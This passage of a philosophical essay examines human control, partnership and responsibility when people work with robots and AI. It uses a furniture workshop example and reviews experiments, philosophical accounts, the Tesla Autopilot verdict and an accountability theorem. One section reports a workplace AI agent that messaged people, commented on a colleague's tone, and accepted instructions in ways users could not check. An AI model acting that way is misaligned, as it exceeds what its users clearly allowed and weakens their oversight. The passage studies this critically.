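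This measure also counts random choices as the person's own. If she ignored the camera and tossed a coin for each leg, her share would be 1. If she always did the opposite of what the camera recommended, her share would be 0, because an outsider could predict every decision from the camera's output. So a high share shows that the machine doesn't determine the outcome, but not that the person is using her judgement.

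### When people overrule a better machine

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the formula's predictions with what people did. In their first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed how a classification system had judged the item. Each student saw 100 items with a system that judged 69 per cent correctly and 100 with one that judged 87 per cent correctly. Half the students saw heights that overlapped so much that they were no better at the task than the weaker system. The other half saw less overlap and could do about as well as the stronger one.

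The predicted shares below assume that people combine their own judgement with the light in the best possible way.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except for weaker students with the stronger system, who kept almost four times the share they should have. Their extra influence made the results worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. An employer who kept people's share high to protect their part in decisions could therefore end up with more errors, and in a workshop some of those errors could hurt a customer.

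Douer and Meyer also asked participants to rate their own contribution, and the ratings correlated strongly with the predictions across both experiments. So people's impressions of their own influence can be quite accurate. But in the first experiment the students learned after every item whether they had been right, which would have helped them judge both themselves and the system. The fitter wouldn't get that feedback after accepting a cracked leg, which may not break until months later in a customer's kitchen.

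### Who directs whom at work

In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance who would make the final decision. Workplaces that adopt AI agents often have to settle this as they go along. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) examined a software agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent took part in team chats and shared documents. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people without being asked.

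The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, including 11 software engineers and three programme managers. The interviewees had used the agent for one week to five months. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, but a separate group of researchers from the same organisation chose the participants and analysed the interviews. This group sought out people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show which disagreements exist but not how common each view is.

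The interviewees disagreed about whether the agent should direct people. One said people don't want to be "babysat" by an agent, but also wanted it to challenge people as a good programme manager would. Another thought only a manager should give feedback on behaviour. But one interviewee, a manager, saw some value in an agent that would point out their bad behaviour in the team chat when nobody else dared to.

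Directing the agent was not simple either. One interviewee compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. When the interviewee told it to respond less, it would agree, but they couldn't see where it had recorded the instruction. People have less control over a machine when they can't check whether their instructions have taken effect.

The agent had no formal power over anyone, but some people changed their behaviour because of it, in ways that a list of its permitted decisions would not show. After it commented privately on a colleague's tone, one interviewee felt a need to be very positive all the time. Others moved sensitive conversations to places it couldn't read. One noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues did nothing because they assumed somebody was dealing with it.

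People could also be listed as having given permission without feeling that they had given it. The agent was supposed to send private messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, and each team could set the list. But one interviewee complained that nobody on the team had ever accepted this. Qadri and colleagues think the outcome depended on how the team's administrator had set up the list and explained it. One person who felt that the company had imposed the agent objected, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Teams that felt they had chosen the agent were more patient with its mistakes, and some gave it easy tasks first, as they would a new colleague.

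These are people's own accounts, from one company where staff are used to trying new technology. The agent had no body and couldn't physically injure anyone, so people working beside a robot arm may want firmer control. But the interviews show that much of the agent's influence was on how people behaved towards one another, not on yes-or-no decisions, and the share formula would miss this.

### Authority without influence

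Suppose the fitter agrees with the camera on 99 legs in 100 and can overrule it on any of them. Her share is about 0.08. She may examine every leg and agree with the camera because both are nearly always right, or she may press whichever button the screen suggests. If she examines the legs, she is still deciding which ones to use, because she would have answered differently if a leg had looked different. If she follows the screen, she is only confirming the camera's decision, although she has the same authority to overrule it.

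The workshop could find out which it is by having the camera give wrong recommendations for 20 legs of known quality, then checking those legs again before anyone uses them. If she corrects 19, she usually agrees with the camera because she has looked at the legs herself, whereas if she corrects only one, she is mostly following the camera. The manager should not reveal which legs are in the test but should tell her that such tests take place, since otherwise the workshop would be testing her secretly, as some of the autonomous cars did with other drivers.

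Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading, because the human's share is often low whatever the formal arrangement. They are right that requiring human approval doesn't guarantee human judgement, but a low share doesn't show that judgement is missing. With the earlier figures, her vetoes are worthwhile overall if more than one in 1,000 is correct. Because the share formula counts every leg equally, a rare veto would barely change her share, however much it saved.

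Her authority means much less if she has no evidence of her own about a particular leg, for example because the camera sits inside a closed machine and she sees only the word "accept". The same is true if she can see the leg but has only half a second to look at it. A manager who oversees the system from an office, as European law may allow, could easily be in this position. Someone who only confirms recommendations is not deciding about the legs in any useful sense, even if others blame her when one breaks.

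The fitter may still be able to decide whether to use the camera. People often delegate decisions, and a fitter who checks the camera's record and chooses to rely on it has made a real choice. The participants who liked having the robot assign their jobs had not quite delegated that decision, because the researchers set up the arrangement and the participants couldn't end it. To delegate fully, the fitter must know roughly how well the camera performs and be able to take the decision back.

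The fitter may lose that ability if her skill fades from disuse, as Bainbridge warned. After a year of following the screen, she may still have the right to switch the camera off but be much worse at finding cracks than she was when the workshop installed it.

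## Is the person a partner of the robot or its user?

Suppose an oak table is too heavy for either the fitter or the arm to turn over alone. She lifts one end while the arm lifts the other, and the table goes over. Most people would say they turned it over together. Another possibility is that the arm is only something she uses, like a hoist, and she turned the table over herself with its help. It may also be that the agent is the whole unit, and she is one of its parts.

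The share of decisions a person makes doesn't settle whether she is the robot's partner or its user, since a junior partner may make very few and a skilled user may make all of them. Her sense of agency doesn't settle it either, because people can also feel agency over a robot's actions. Philosophers have instead asked what a machine must be capable of before it can act with a person.

### Collaborator or instrument

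Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, defends a kind of partnership, mainly for automated cars and military robots. He grades agency by what an agent can do:

- Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has this much.
- Principled agency is doing so within rules, as an automated car keeps to traffic rules.
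- Supervised agency is following rules under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
- Responsible agency adds the ability to understand criticism, and to defend one's conduct or change it in reply.

The arm has every grade of agency except responsible agency, at least within its narrow job. The fitter has all the grades, including supervised agency, because the manager can stop her too.

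A supervised agent may still be acting alone, as when a child plays with toys on their own initiative while a parent watches. But if the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and supervises the raking, Nyholm thinks they are doing the gardening together, even if the child does most of the work, because the goal is the parent's. He says the same of today's machines, which pursue goals that people set and supervise. If an adult has a child do most of a bank robbery, we hold the adult responsible. Likewise, people can remain responsible for a collaboration in which a machine does most of the work.

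But someone other than the fitter may be responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. The fitter can stop the arm and is best placed to observe it, but the arm follows the owner's preferences and the engineers understand how it works. Nyholm finds such divided cases very difficult and doesn't try to settle them. He also accepts that his account doesn't cover a robot that nobody can control.

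Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants that machines have supervised agency but denies that this amounts to acting together. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. Philosophers usually say that the strangers lack a shared intention, but they disagree about what one is:

- For Margaret Gilbert, the participants make a commitment that obliges each to do her part and entitles her to the other's.
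- For John Searle, each has an intention of the form "we intend to do this", which he regards as a basic feature of biological creatures.
- For Michael Bratman, each intends that they do it, and intends that they do it because of both their intentions and by plans that fit together. All this must be common knowledge between them.

The arm can't have obligations and isn't biological, so only Bratman's account could count it as a partner. Köhler argues that a supervised machine needn't meet Bratman's conditions either. An automated car can take a passenger home without either of them intending that they drive home together. It is enough that the car's goal is to reach the address and the passenger intends to use it to get there.

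Köhler proposes that people use such machines as instruments, much as they use working animals. A police dog pursues goals of its own, but we judge its trainer and handler by how well they trained it, controlled it and limited the risk. He sees no moral difference between exposing a bystander to a 5 per cent risk of harm from a dog and to the same risk from a machine that behaves randomly. We can then explain why people are responsible for what the arm does without showing that it shares anyone's intentions.

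I think Köhler is right that supervision alone isn't collaboration. But his counterexample is a car whose passenger can sit back, whereas the arm has to adjust its lift to the fitter's. Some roboticists build robots that model a person's intentions and knowledge and use that model to plan, as Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) describe in *Interacting with Machines*. Köhler also assumes a functionalist theory of mind, in which a state is an intention if it has the right causes and effects. On that theory, software that represented turning the table over as something the arm and the fitter do together, and fitted its plan to hers, could largely meet Bratman's conditions. Köhler allows in a note that this may be possible, though he thinks most machines won't need it.

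It is also unclear who uses the arm. The fitter didn't buy it, and software assigns work to both her and the arm. She is more like a police dog's handler, who follows someone else's orders and works with a dog the force owns. The arm's owner is more clearly its user than she is.

### Lifting the table together

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, analyses a similar job, two men lifting a piano onto a truck. Applied to two people turning over the oak table, his conditions for a joint action are roughly these:

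1. Each person intentionally does her own part.
2. Each does it if, and only if, she believes that the other has done, is doing or will do the other part.
3. Each does it in order to get the table turned over.
4. Both correctly believe, and know of each other's belief, that each is doing her part.
5. They have the same mutual knowledge about conditions 2 and 3.

The participants' goals must also depend on one another. If two soldiers fire at a drone that either could shoot down alone, they want the same result, but each would want it whatever the other wanted. By contrast, neither person can sensibly aim to turn over the oak table unless the other does too.

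If the arm replaces one of the two people, the conditions aren't met, because Miller denies that robots have beliefs or intentions. He thinks these require an agent who could, at least in principle, be conscious of them. But the arm has a function, which it can carry out in step with the fitter. When two robots work together in this way, Miller calls it a "joint doing". He also allows mixed pairs, in which one result achieves the person's end and fulfils the robot's function. Here that result is the table being turned over, which happens because the fitter acts and the arm performs its function.

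He applies the same distinction to jobs. A robot might fill a simple organisational role, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse. An institutional role, such as police officer, also comes with rights and duties, many of them moral, and a robot cannot recognise a duty or act for the sake of one. People can control a robot, but they cannot have authority over it as a manager has over an employee.

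This makes the standing claim very hard to defend for present machines. Suppose the fitter has a duty to keep unsafe tables from reaching customers, and the owner replaces her with a second arm that inspects tables just as well. The arm takes over the inspecting but not the duty, so nobody in the workshop has that duty unless the owner gives it to another person.

Miller's other, weaker argument is that robots are mere instruments because they cannot choose their ultimate ends. But the fitter didn't choose the workshop's purpose either, and she isn't an instrument. Miller could reply that people at every level help work out what an institution's goal requires. His example is the Second World War, in which politicians, officers and scientists all helped determine what winning would involve. He adds that AI trained on past cases could not have filled the key roles in building the first atomic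 bomb, because nothing like it had existed. That is a claim about ability, so better machines could prove it wrong without having a sense of duty.

He restricts his analysis to existing robots, which is a reasonable precaution. But he also calls robots "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions, and evidence about existing robots can't establish that.

Whether a partner must be conscious is a separate dispute. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that most theories of joint action, apart from Bratman's, presuppose subjective experience, and that a machine without feelings or desires could imitate a commitment but not make one. They also hold that a partner in the full social sense must be something we could treat as an end in itself, and that a robot doesn't qualify just because it seems like a partner to the person beside it.

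They still accept weaker kinds of partnership. If a person and a machine pursue separate goals but take account of each other, they are coordinating. If they share a goal that a person has set, they are collaborating if people have anticipated everything the machine might do, and cooperating if not. The fitter and a scripted arm would collaborate in turning over the table. If the arm worked out its own way of lifting, they would cooperate. Neither requires the arm to be conscious.

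### The whole unit as the agent

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, rejects the assumption that each action belongs to an individual. A student's search for a book in a library's online catalogue needs the student, the database, the software and the hardware, so Hanson concludes that all of these carry out the search together. On this view, the fitter and the arm form a single agent that turns the table over, and moral responsibility for the result belongs to that agent as a whole.

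Most people would object that only the fitter knows what she is doing and can choose to do otherwise, while the arm is only a cause, like wind that blows down a tree. Hanson accepts that only people have awareness and choice, and he doesn't claim that a car used in a murder is responsible by itself. But he argues that nobody is responsible for running somebody over unless it happens, and the murderers couldn't have done it without the car. He also points out that people's and machines' contributions can be hard to separate. Eurotransplant uses computers to rank patients waiting for organs. Hanson thinks that if its software learned from experience, it would eventually become impossible to say which part of the system did what.

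The argument that whatever an action requires is part of the agent includes too much, because a murder requires a victim, who would then be part of the agent responsible for it. Hanson leaves out things that make little difference, such as the make of the car, and things that are always present, such as gravity, but a victim fits neither description. Something besides being necessary must make a thing part of an agent. Control is an obvious candidate, and by that criterion the agents would be the people. Ronald Giere replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Human Moral Responsibility Is Moral Responsibility Enough* (2008).

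Hanson also observes that a woman has far more responsibility as a president who can order a nuclear attack than as a cyclist. Since she is the same woman, he thinks the difference must lie in what she is combined with. A simpler explanation is that she has to take more care because she can do more harm.

We can say that the workshop made a table, just as we say that a team won a match. This account makes the fitter literally part of something larger, but not a component in the engineers' sense. She supplies awareness and choice, which a second robot arm with her speed and error rate couldn't, and Hanson agrees that without them there would be no responsibility.

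### Agents that can promise only for themselves

Promise theory describes people and machines more uniformly than any of these accounts. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies it to people, software, cells and even door handles, all of which it counts as agents, meaning things whose behaviour no outside influence can fully determine. The theory was proposed in 2004 for CFEngine, a program that manages computers in data centres. Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

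A promise in this sense is an intention that an agent has signalled to others. It doesn't require intelligence, and it takes two promises to cooperate, an offer (+b) and an acceptance (−b). Only what they have in common has any effect. Suppose the arm offers to announce each jolt with a light and a beep, but the fitter wears ear protection and accepts only the light:

{light, beep} ∩ {light} = {light}

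An engineer who looked only at the arm's offer would count two warnings where she gets one.

The fitter may also make a conditional promise, such as to lift her end if the arm lifts the other. This is a full promise only if the arm promises to lift and she makes it known that she is relying on that. Trying to make an agent accept something without such an arrangement is an imposition, which Burgess compares to throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. By this definition, Lamon and colleagues' allocator imposes a task when, without negotiation, it sends a worker the action she has just refused.

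I find this the most useful account for an engineer, because it exposes assumptions that a list of capabilities hides. A schedule entry such as "fitter fastens leg 3" contains a promise that only the fitter can make. The engineer has to find out whether she has made it and what she is relying on. A replacement for the fitter or the arm would have to make its own promises, and whichever of the two remained would have to accept them. So Burgess can describe people and robots in the same terms without assuming that they are interchangeable. His account still allows for interchangeable components, since two arms that kept the same promises could fill the same role.

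The theory is much less convincing about responsibility. According to Burgess's Downstream Principle, the agent that receives a promise has the final power over the outcome. If the promise fails, the receiver has only its own policy to blame, because it could have arranged an alternative. That is sensible advice for a company that relies on a single data centre, but the fitter can't choose another robot arm. The principle would also blame the customer whose table collapses, because the customer is further downstream than anyone in the workshop.

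Burgess avoids the worst conclusion by separating causal responsibility from moral responsibility, and he leaves the moral kind, which he calls a subjective human assessment, to norms and law. One could therefore use his theory to describe every exchange between the fitter and the arm without mentioning that only the fitter can be to blame. This omission does no harm if engineers use the theory to find missing arrangements, but the theory cannot show that the fitter and the arm have equal standing.

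### Teammate or tool?

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman wants designers to stop building "teammates" and build "tele-bots", which are devices that people control, or "supertools", which make people more capable. He argues that computers are never responsible or liable and that creative work comes from people. He also thinks the teammate model leads designers to imitate human abilities when a computer could do something better. In one of his examples, designers had a rescue robot describe its video images to the operators in text messages, although the operators would have learned more, and faster, from a picture.

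He quotes Groom and Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates". In their view, the word "teammate" encourages people to expect that a robot can fill a human role, and people react badly when it can't.

Other researchers call machines partners because of how they interact with people. Schmidt and Loidolt quote Strasser, who thinks the word is justified if artificial agents use social and cognitive abilities to take part in a two-way exchange of social information. This is compatible with much of what Shneiderman says, because a robot arm could respond to the fitter's gestures and signal its planned movements without being liable for anything.

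Shneiderman's model fits some machines better than others. His examples include surgical robots, drones and Mars rovers, all of which have dedicated operators. The fitter needs both hands for the table, so she can't also steer the arm. It has to adjust to her without a command for each movement, and she has to know what it will do next. Johnson and colleagues' coactive design is meant to provide this, and it doesn't require the arm to have a face or a voice. Shneiderman accepts a high degree of automation in a tele-bot and doesn't mind if users call their computers teammates, so he might well approve of an arm designed this way, whatever its designers called it.

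*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) takes a position between the two. Parks describes the capacities of people and machines as "neither identical nor interchangeable". He argues that autonomy is truly shared only if a system combines a machine's computing power with human attentiveness and somebody can answer to the people affected. He compares a good system to a prosthesis, which extends a person's abilities without taking over from her.

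One of Parks's examples is the QT robot, which therapists use with autistic children. The therapist stays in the room, adjusts the robot's prompts when a child fidgets or looks away, and ends each session with practice between people. Parks contrasts this with companion robots that companies sell to adults as friends, for use without supervision.

Parks proposes to tell help from replacement by asking whether people could still care for one another without the AI, even if more slowly or less precisely. If they couldn't, the machine is close to being a substitute. The workshop's camera passes this test if the fitter can still inspect the legs herself. But a machine can be indispensable to a person without replacing her. A nurse may be unable to lift a patient without a powered hoist, yet the hoist replaces nobody. The same is true of the prosthetic leg in Parks's own comparison, since its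 wearer may be unable to walk without it. It would be better to ask whether, while the machine is working, a person is still paying attention to whoever might be harmed.

### Which disagreements are about words

The table compares what each account requires, using the oak table and an arm like those in use today.

| Account | What the arm needs in order to take part | What happens when the table goes over | Who is responsible |
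|---|---|---|---|
| Nyholm | Goal-directed behaviour under supervision, for a goal that people set | Fitter and arm collaborate | The people who direct and supervise it |
| Köhler | A shared intention | Somebody uses the arm as an instrument | Its users and designers |
| Miller | Beliefs, intentions and a collective end | The fitter acts and the arm functions | People only |
| Hanson | A necessary contribution | One combined agent acts | The combined agent |
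| Burgess | Promises that it makes and accepts | Two agents cooperate | Causally, whoever relied on the promise; morally, outside the theory |

Nyholm and Köhler could agree on everything the arm does, who set its goal and who is responsible, and still disagree about whether it collaborates. Their dispute is mostly about the word "collaborate", and they could settle it by using that word for work towards a goal that one side sets, and "act together" for cases with a shared intention. The word "promise" causes similar confusion, because Gilbert's participants owe each other something, whereas an agent that promises in Burgess's sense may owe nothing.

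Other disagreements depend on checkable facts. Engineers can inspect the arm's software to see whether it represents the fitter's goal or only reacts to force. Researchers could give two groups the same arm, call it a teammate to one and a tool to the other, and measure how often people in each group rely on it when they shouldn't. The result would matter to Shneiderman's argument even if everyone agreed that the arm cannot be liable.

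No such test would settle whether an intention requires the possibility of consciousness, as Miller believes, or only the right causes and effects, as Köhler assumes, because the arm would lift the table the same way in either case. This is a real disagreement about minds, and it will matter more if engineers build machines that meet every functional condition for acting together.

Hanson's claim about responsibility is also partly about the meaning of the word, since he acknowledges that he uses it differently in his theory. But the claim could have practical effects. If a leg breaks and the workshop blames "the system" in its report, the customer still needs somebody to explain what happened and pay for the damage.

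## Who is answerable when the joint system does harm?

If a table leg gives way and injures a customer, the workshop can repair, reprogram or scrap the robot arm that fitted it. The human fitter can lose her job over the same failure, and the customer can sue her. If she was reckless enough, a prosecutor can charge her.

Some engineers describe robots as accountable. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) defines accountability as a relation between an agent that makes decisions and a principal, the person or organisation it answers to. The paper applies this definition to a car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while Uber was testing it. In this analysis, the car was the agent, its video and logs were its account of the crash, and the sanction was that Uber stopped its fleet. But Uber, rather than the car, bore the loss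 from that sanction.

Kacianka and colleagues insist that a principal must have legal standing, because otherwise nobody could sue it. The agent needs legal standing for the same reason, since the customer can't sue the arm for her medical bills. Some person or company has to answer to her, and it isn't always obvious which. In the Uber case, Kacianka and colleagues thought the principal could be Uber, the safety driver or a regulator, depending on how one models the crash.

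### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

In some cases, nobody may be responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning may cause harm that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, and it may then be unfair to hold any of them responsible. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers and the commanding officer may have had too little control to deserve the blame, and nobody can punish the weapon.

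This argument is weaker if we distinguish between predicting a particular error and predicting how often errors happen. The makers of the workshop's leg camera can't predict which cracked leg it will pass next, but they can test it and find that it passes, for example, one in 20 cracked legs. They can then answer for selling a camera with that error rate, and the owner can answer for relying on it. The gap then covers only harm that nobody had reason to expect even after proper testing, which also happens with new medicines and bridges.

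Philosophers disagree about how serious the rest of the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises the debate. Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a real problem, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four of them, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. This distinction is useful after an accident because, even if nobody deserves blame for the broken leg, somebody can still explain it to the customer, report it to the authorities and make sure it doesn't happen again.

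The opposite mistake is to blame whoever was closest to the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Uber crash is at least partly an example. According to Kacianka and colleagues, the developers had disabled the car's collision avoidance because it interfered with the computer control. They relied on a safety driver to intervene, and she did not notice the pedestrian in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Crash investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't blameless. But the developers had disabled a safeguard against this kind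 of lapse, and only she was convicted of a crime.

Both mistakes can arise when designers, managers and an operator each have a little control. An investigator may conclude that none of them had enough to be responsible, or may blame the operator because she was there. An organisation worried about a gap in responsibility can also fill it in advance by making somebody approve every decision, which gives it someone to blame even if that person has no real control.

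### How people distribute blame

Researchers can test whether people actually blame the nearest human. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans recruited online to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The researchers were partly responding to a fatal crash in 2016, when neither the driver of a Tesla nor Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, braked for a lorry. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but no evidence for it emerged.

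In their first experiment, each imaginary car had a main driver and a backup who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Each of the 786 participants judged two crashes with one type of car. In one crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. The table shows the averages of the two ratings combined.

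| Main driver, backup | Only the backup erred (main / backup) | Both erred (main / backup) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
| Human, machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine, human | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Machine, machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a machine driver about as much as a human one. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more, whichever of them was the backup. Participants had rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine's ability doesn't explain the difference.

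These results support only part of Elish's idea. The human's rating hardly depended on the partner. It was 74 for both humans in the all-human car, and 78 or 73 for a human who shared the car with a machine. The machine's rating, however, fell from about 68 with another machine to 57 or 53 with a human. So the human got most of the blame because people blamed the machine less when its partner was human, not because they blamed the human more.

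A second experiment, with 779 people, compared shared cars with cars driven by a human or a machine alone. When a fully automated car failed to swerve, the machine or its maker got an average rating of 76, compared with 60 and 49 in the two kinds of shared car. The person sitting in the fully automated car got 33, despite having no part in the driving. The maker of an ordinary car got a similar rating, 36, when its human driver failed to swerve. The passenger's rating may therefore reflect a reluctance to rate anyone involved near zero, rather than a crumple zone.

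The difference between humans and machines disappeared in a third experiment, with 973 people, in which the car could hit either one pedestrian or five. When both drivers had chosen the course that killed five, the humans' average ratings were 39 and 42, and the machines' were both 37. It was less clear in this experiment what counted as a mistake, since some people think it is wrong to swerve into someone who was not in danger. The difference therefore seems to depend on both drivers making an obvious error.

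Other research gives mixed results. Awad and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Malle and others suggesting that people may blame robots more than humans for the same decision. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments about two gardeners told which fertiliser to use. When one used the wrong fertiliser and plants died, participants nearly always named that gardener, not the chemical, as the cause. They named him more often if he had done it on purpose and less often if it was an accident. But a fertiliser makes no decisions, so people may see a car that chooses its own course as more like a gardener.

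The experiments with cars took place in 2017, when few participants would have ridden in automated cars. Awad and colleagues wonder whether the effect will last once people are used to them. Someone who reads two short stories online also has much less information than a juror.

### A jury divides the fault

Awad and colleagues concluded that if people excuse the machine whenever a human also errs, juries may be too lenient with manufacturers, and governments may have to set safety standards themselves.

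In August 2025, in Benavides v. Tesla, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the fault for a crash of this kind. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the website Electrek, describes the crash. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

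The jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee. It held the company liable for about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

In the terms of the experiments, this was a car with a machine as main driver and a human as backup, and both failed to act. Participants' ratings for that case were 57 for the machine and 73 for the human, which would give the machine a 44 per cent share. The jury also gave the human the larger share, but the numbers aren't really comparable, because participants could have given both drivers 100, while the jury's shares had to total 100 per cent. Tesla has also said that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. A bill for $243 million is hard to describe as lenient, so the verdict fits the prediction about who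 gets more blame better than the worry about weak pressure on manufacturers.

Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The injured man and the dead woman's estate reply that the driver, McGee, was misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). McGee alone was at fault if Tesla is right, but if the plaintiffs are right, the company helped create the false confidence that led him to look away.

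The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla, arguing that such large awards discourage useful innovation. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides were still filing arguments in the autumn of 2026.

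A manufacturers' association raises an objection that matters more for joint systems in general. It argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). That would be unfair if nobody could have expected the recklessness, but the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited in 1983 had already shown how badly people watch for rare events. A company that sells a system which needs constant human attention can predict that some drivers' attention will lapse. The driver who reaches for his phone at 62 miles per hour is still at fault, but the company can be too, depending on what it did to keep drivers attentive.

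### A theorem about accountability

The shares the jury assigned added up to 100 per cent, as the law required. In a preprint from April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that, for some groups of people and machines that react to one another, no fair division of responsibility can add up to 100 per cent. If the fitter adjusts to the arm while the arm adjusts to her, for example, they form a loop with two members.

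The theorem uses two of the paper's measures of a machine's autonomy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the machine does something its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about the machine's beliefs that remains once one knows the supervisor's beliefs, a ratio of the same kind as Douer and Meyer's human share. The machine's compound autonomy is the product of the two, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any machine in such a loop.

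Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only those who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is above some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

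According to the theorem, no division can meet all four conditions if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest loop. The authors call this threshold the accountability horizon. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop react to one another. By attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share in them.
2. Each member would have to predict a machine whose decisions are partly hidden, so no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By foreseeability, no share can be larger than that.
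3. The n shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). If that is less than 1, completeness fails.

Suppose the arm's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.9, so Λ is 0.72. The threshold for two members is 0.5. The fitter and the arm can each have a share of at most 0.28, or 0.56 together, and the remaining 0.44 belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits can't close this gap unless they also make the machine less autonomous. They also conclude that the problem doesn't arise where information flows only one way, such as when people review the output of a program that doesn't react to them.

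The last step is simple arithmetic, but the earlier ones have serious problems. Step 1 leaves out people who affect the loop without belonging to it. Suppose the manager sets the arm's speed in the morning and goes home. That setting changes what the loop's members react to, and a faster arm may be the reason the leg went in badly. The proof treats such outsiders as having no effect because they don't change the rules by which the members react.

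Step 2 doesn't follow either. Suppose a batch of legs is so brittle that 95 per cent of them will break, however the arm fits them. The fitter may have no idea what the arm will do next and still foresee a break with a probability of 0.95, far above the supposed limit of 0.28. A formula in the paper's appendix includes the ordinary probability of the outcome, but the final limit omits that term.

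The foreseeability condition is too strict for rare harms. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a division of responsibility meeting all four conditions always exists below the threshold. Suppose the arm follows a fixed script, so its autonomy is 0, and a leg with a small crack has a 2 per cent chance of breaking. The fitter and the arm can then each have a share of at most 0.02, which leaves at least 96 per cent of the responsibility unassigned, although the arm is completely predictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga rule this out by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which their model doesn't guarantee. A drunk driver will probably get home safely, but if she kills someone, nobody thinks the low odds limit her to a small part of the blame.

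The paper names no journal and reports no peer review. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent with itself.

### What happens if machines get a share

Even if the proof were repaired, it would depend on treating people and machines alike. The completeness condition adds up everyone's shares of responsibility, including the machines'. In one of the paper's examples, a physician, a diagnostic program and a program that recommends treatments form a loop. Their autonomy is well below the threshold, so Tibebu and Shemtaga say responsibility can be divided properly, in proportion to what each member can foresee. If all three can foresee a patient's death equally well, each gets a third of the responsibility. The two programs would then hold two thirds of it, though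 they can't apologise to the family or compensate them.

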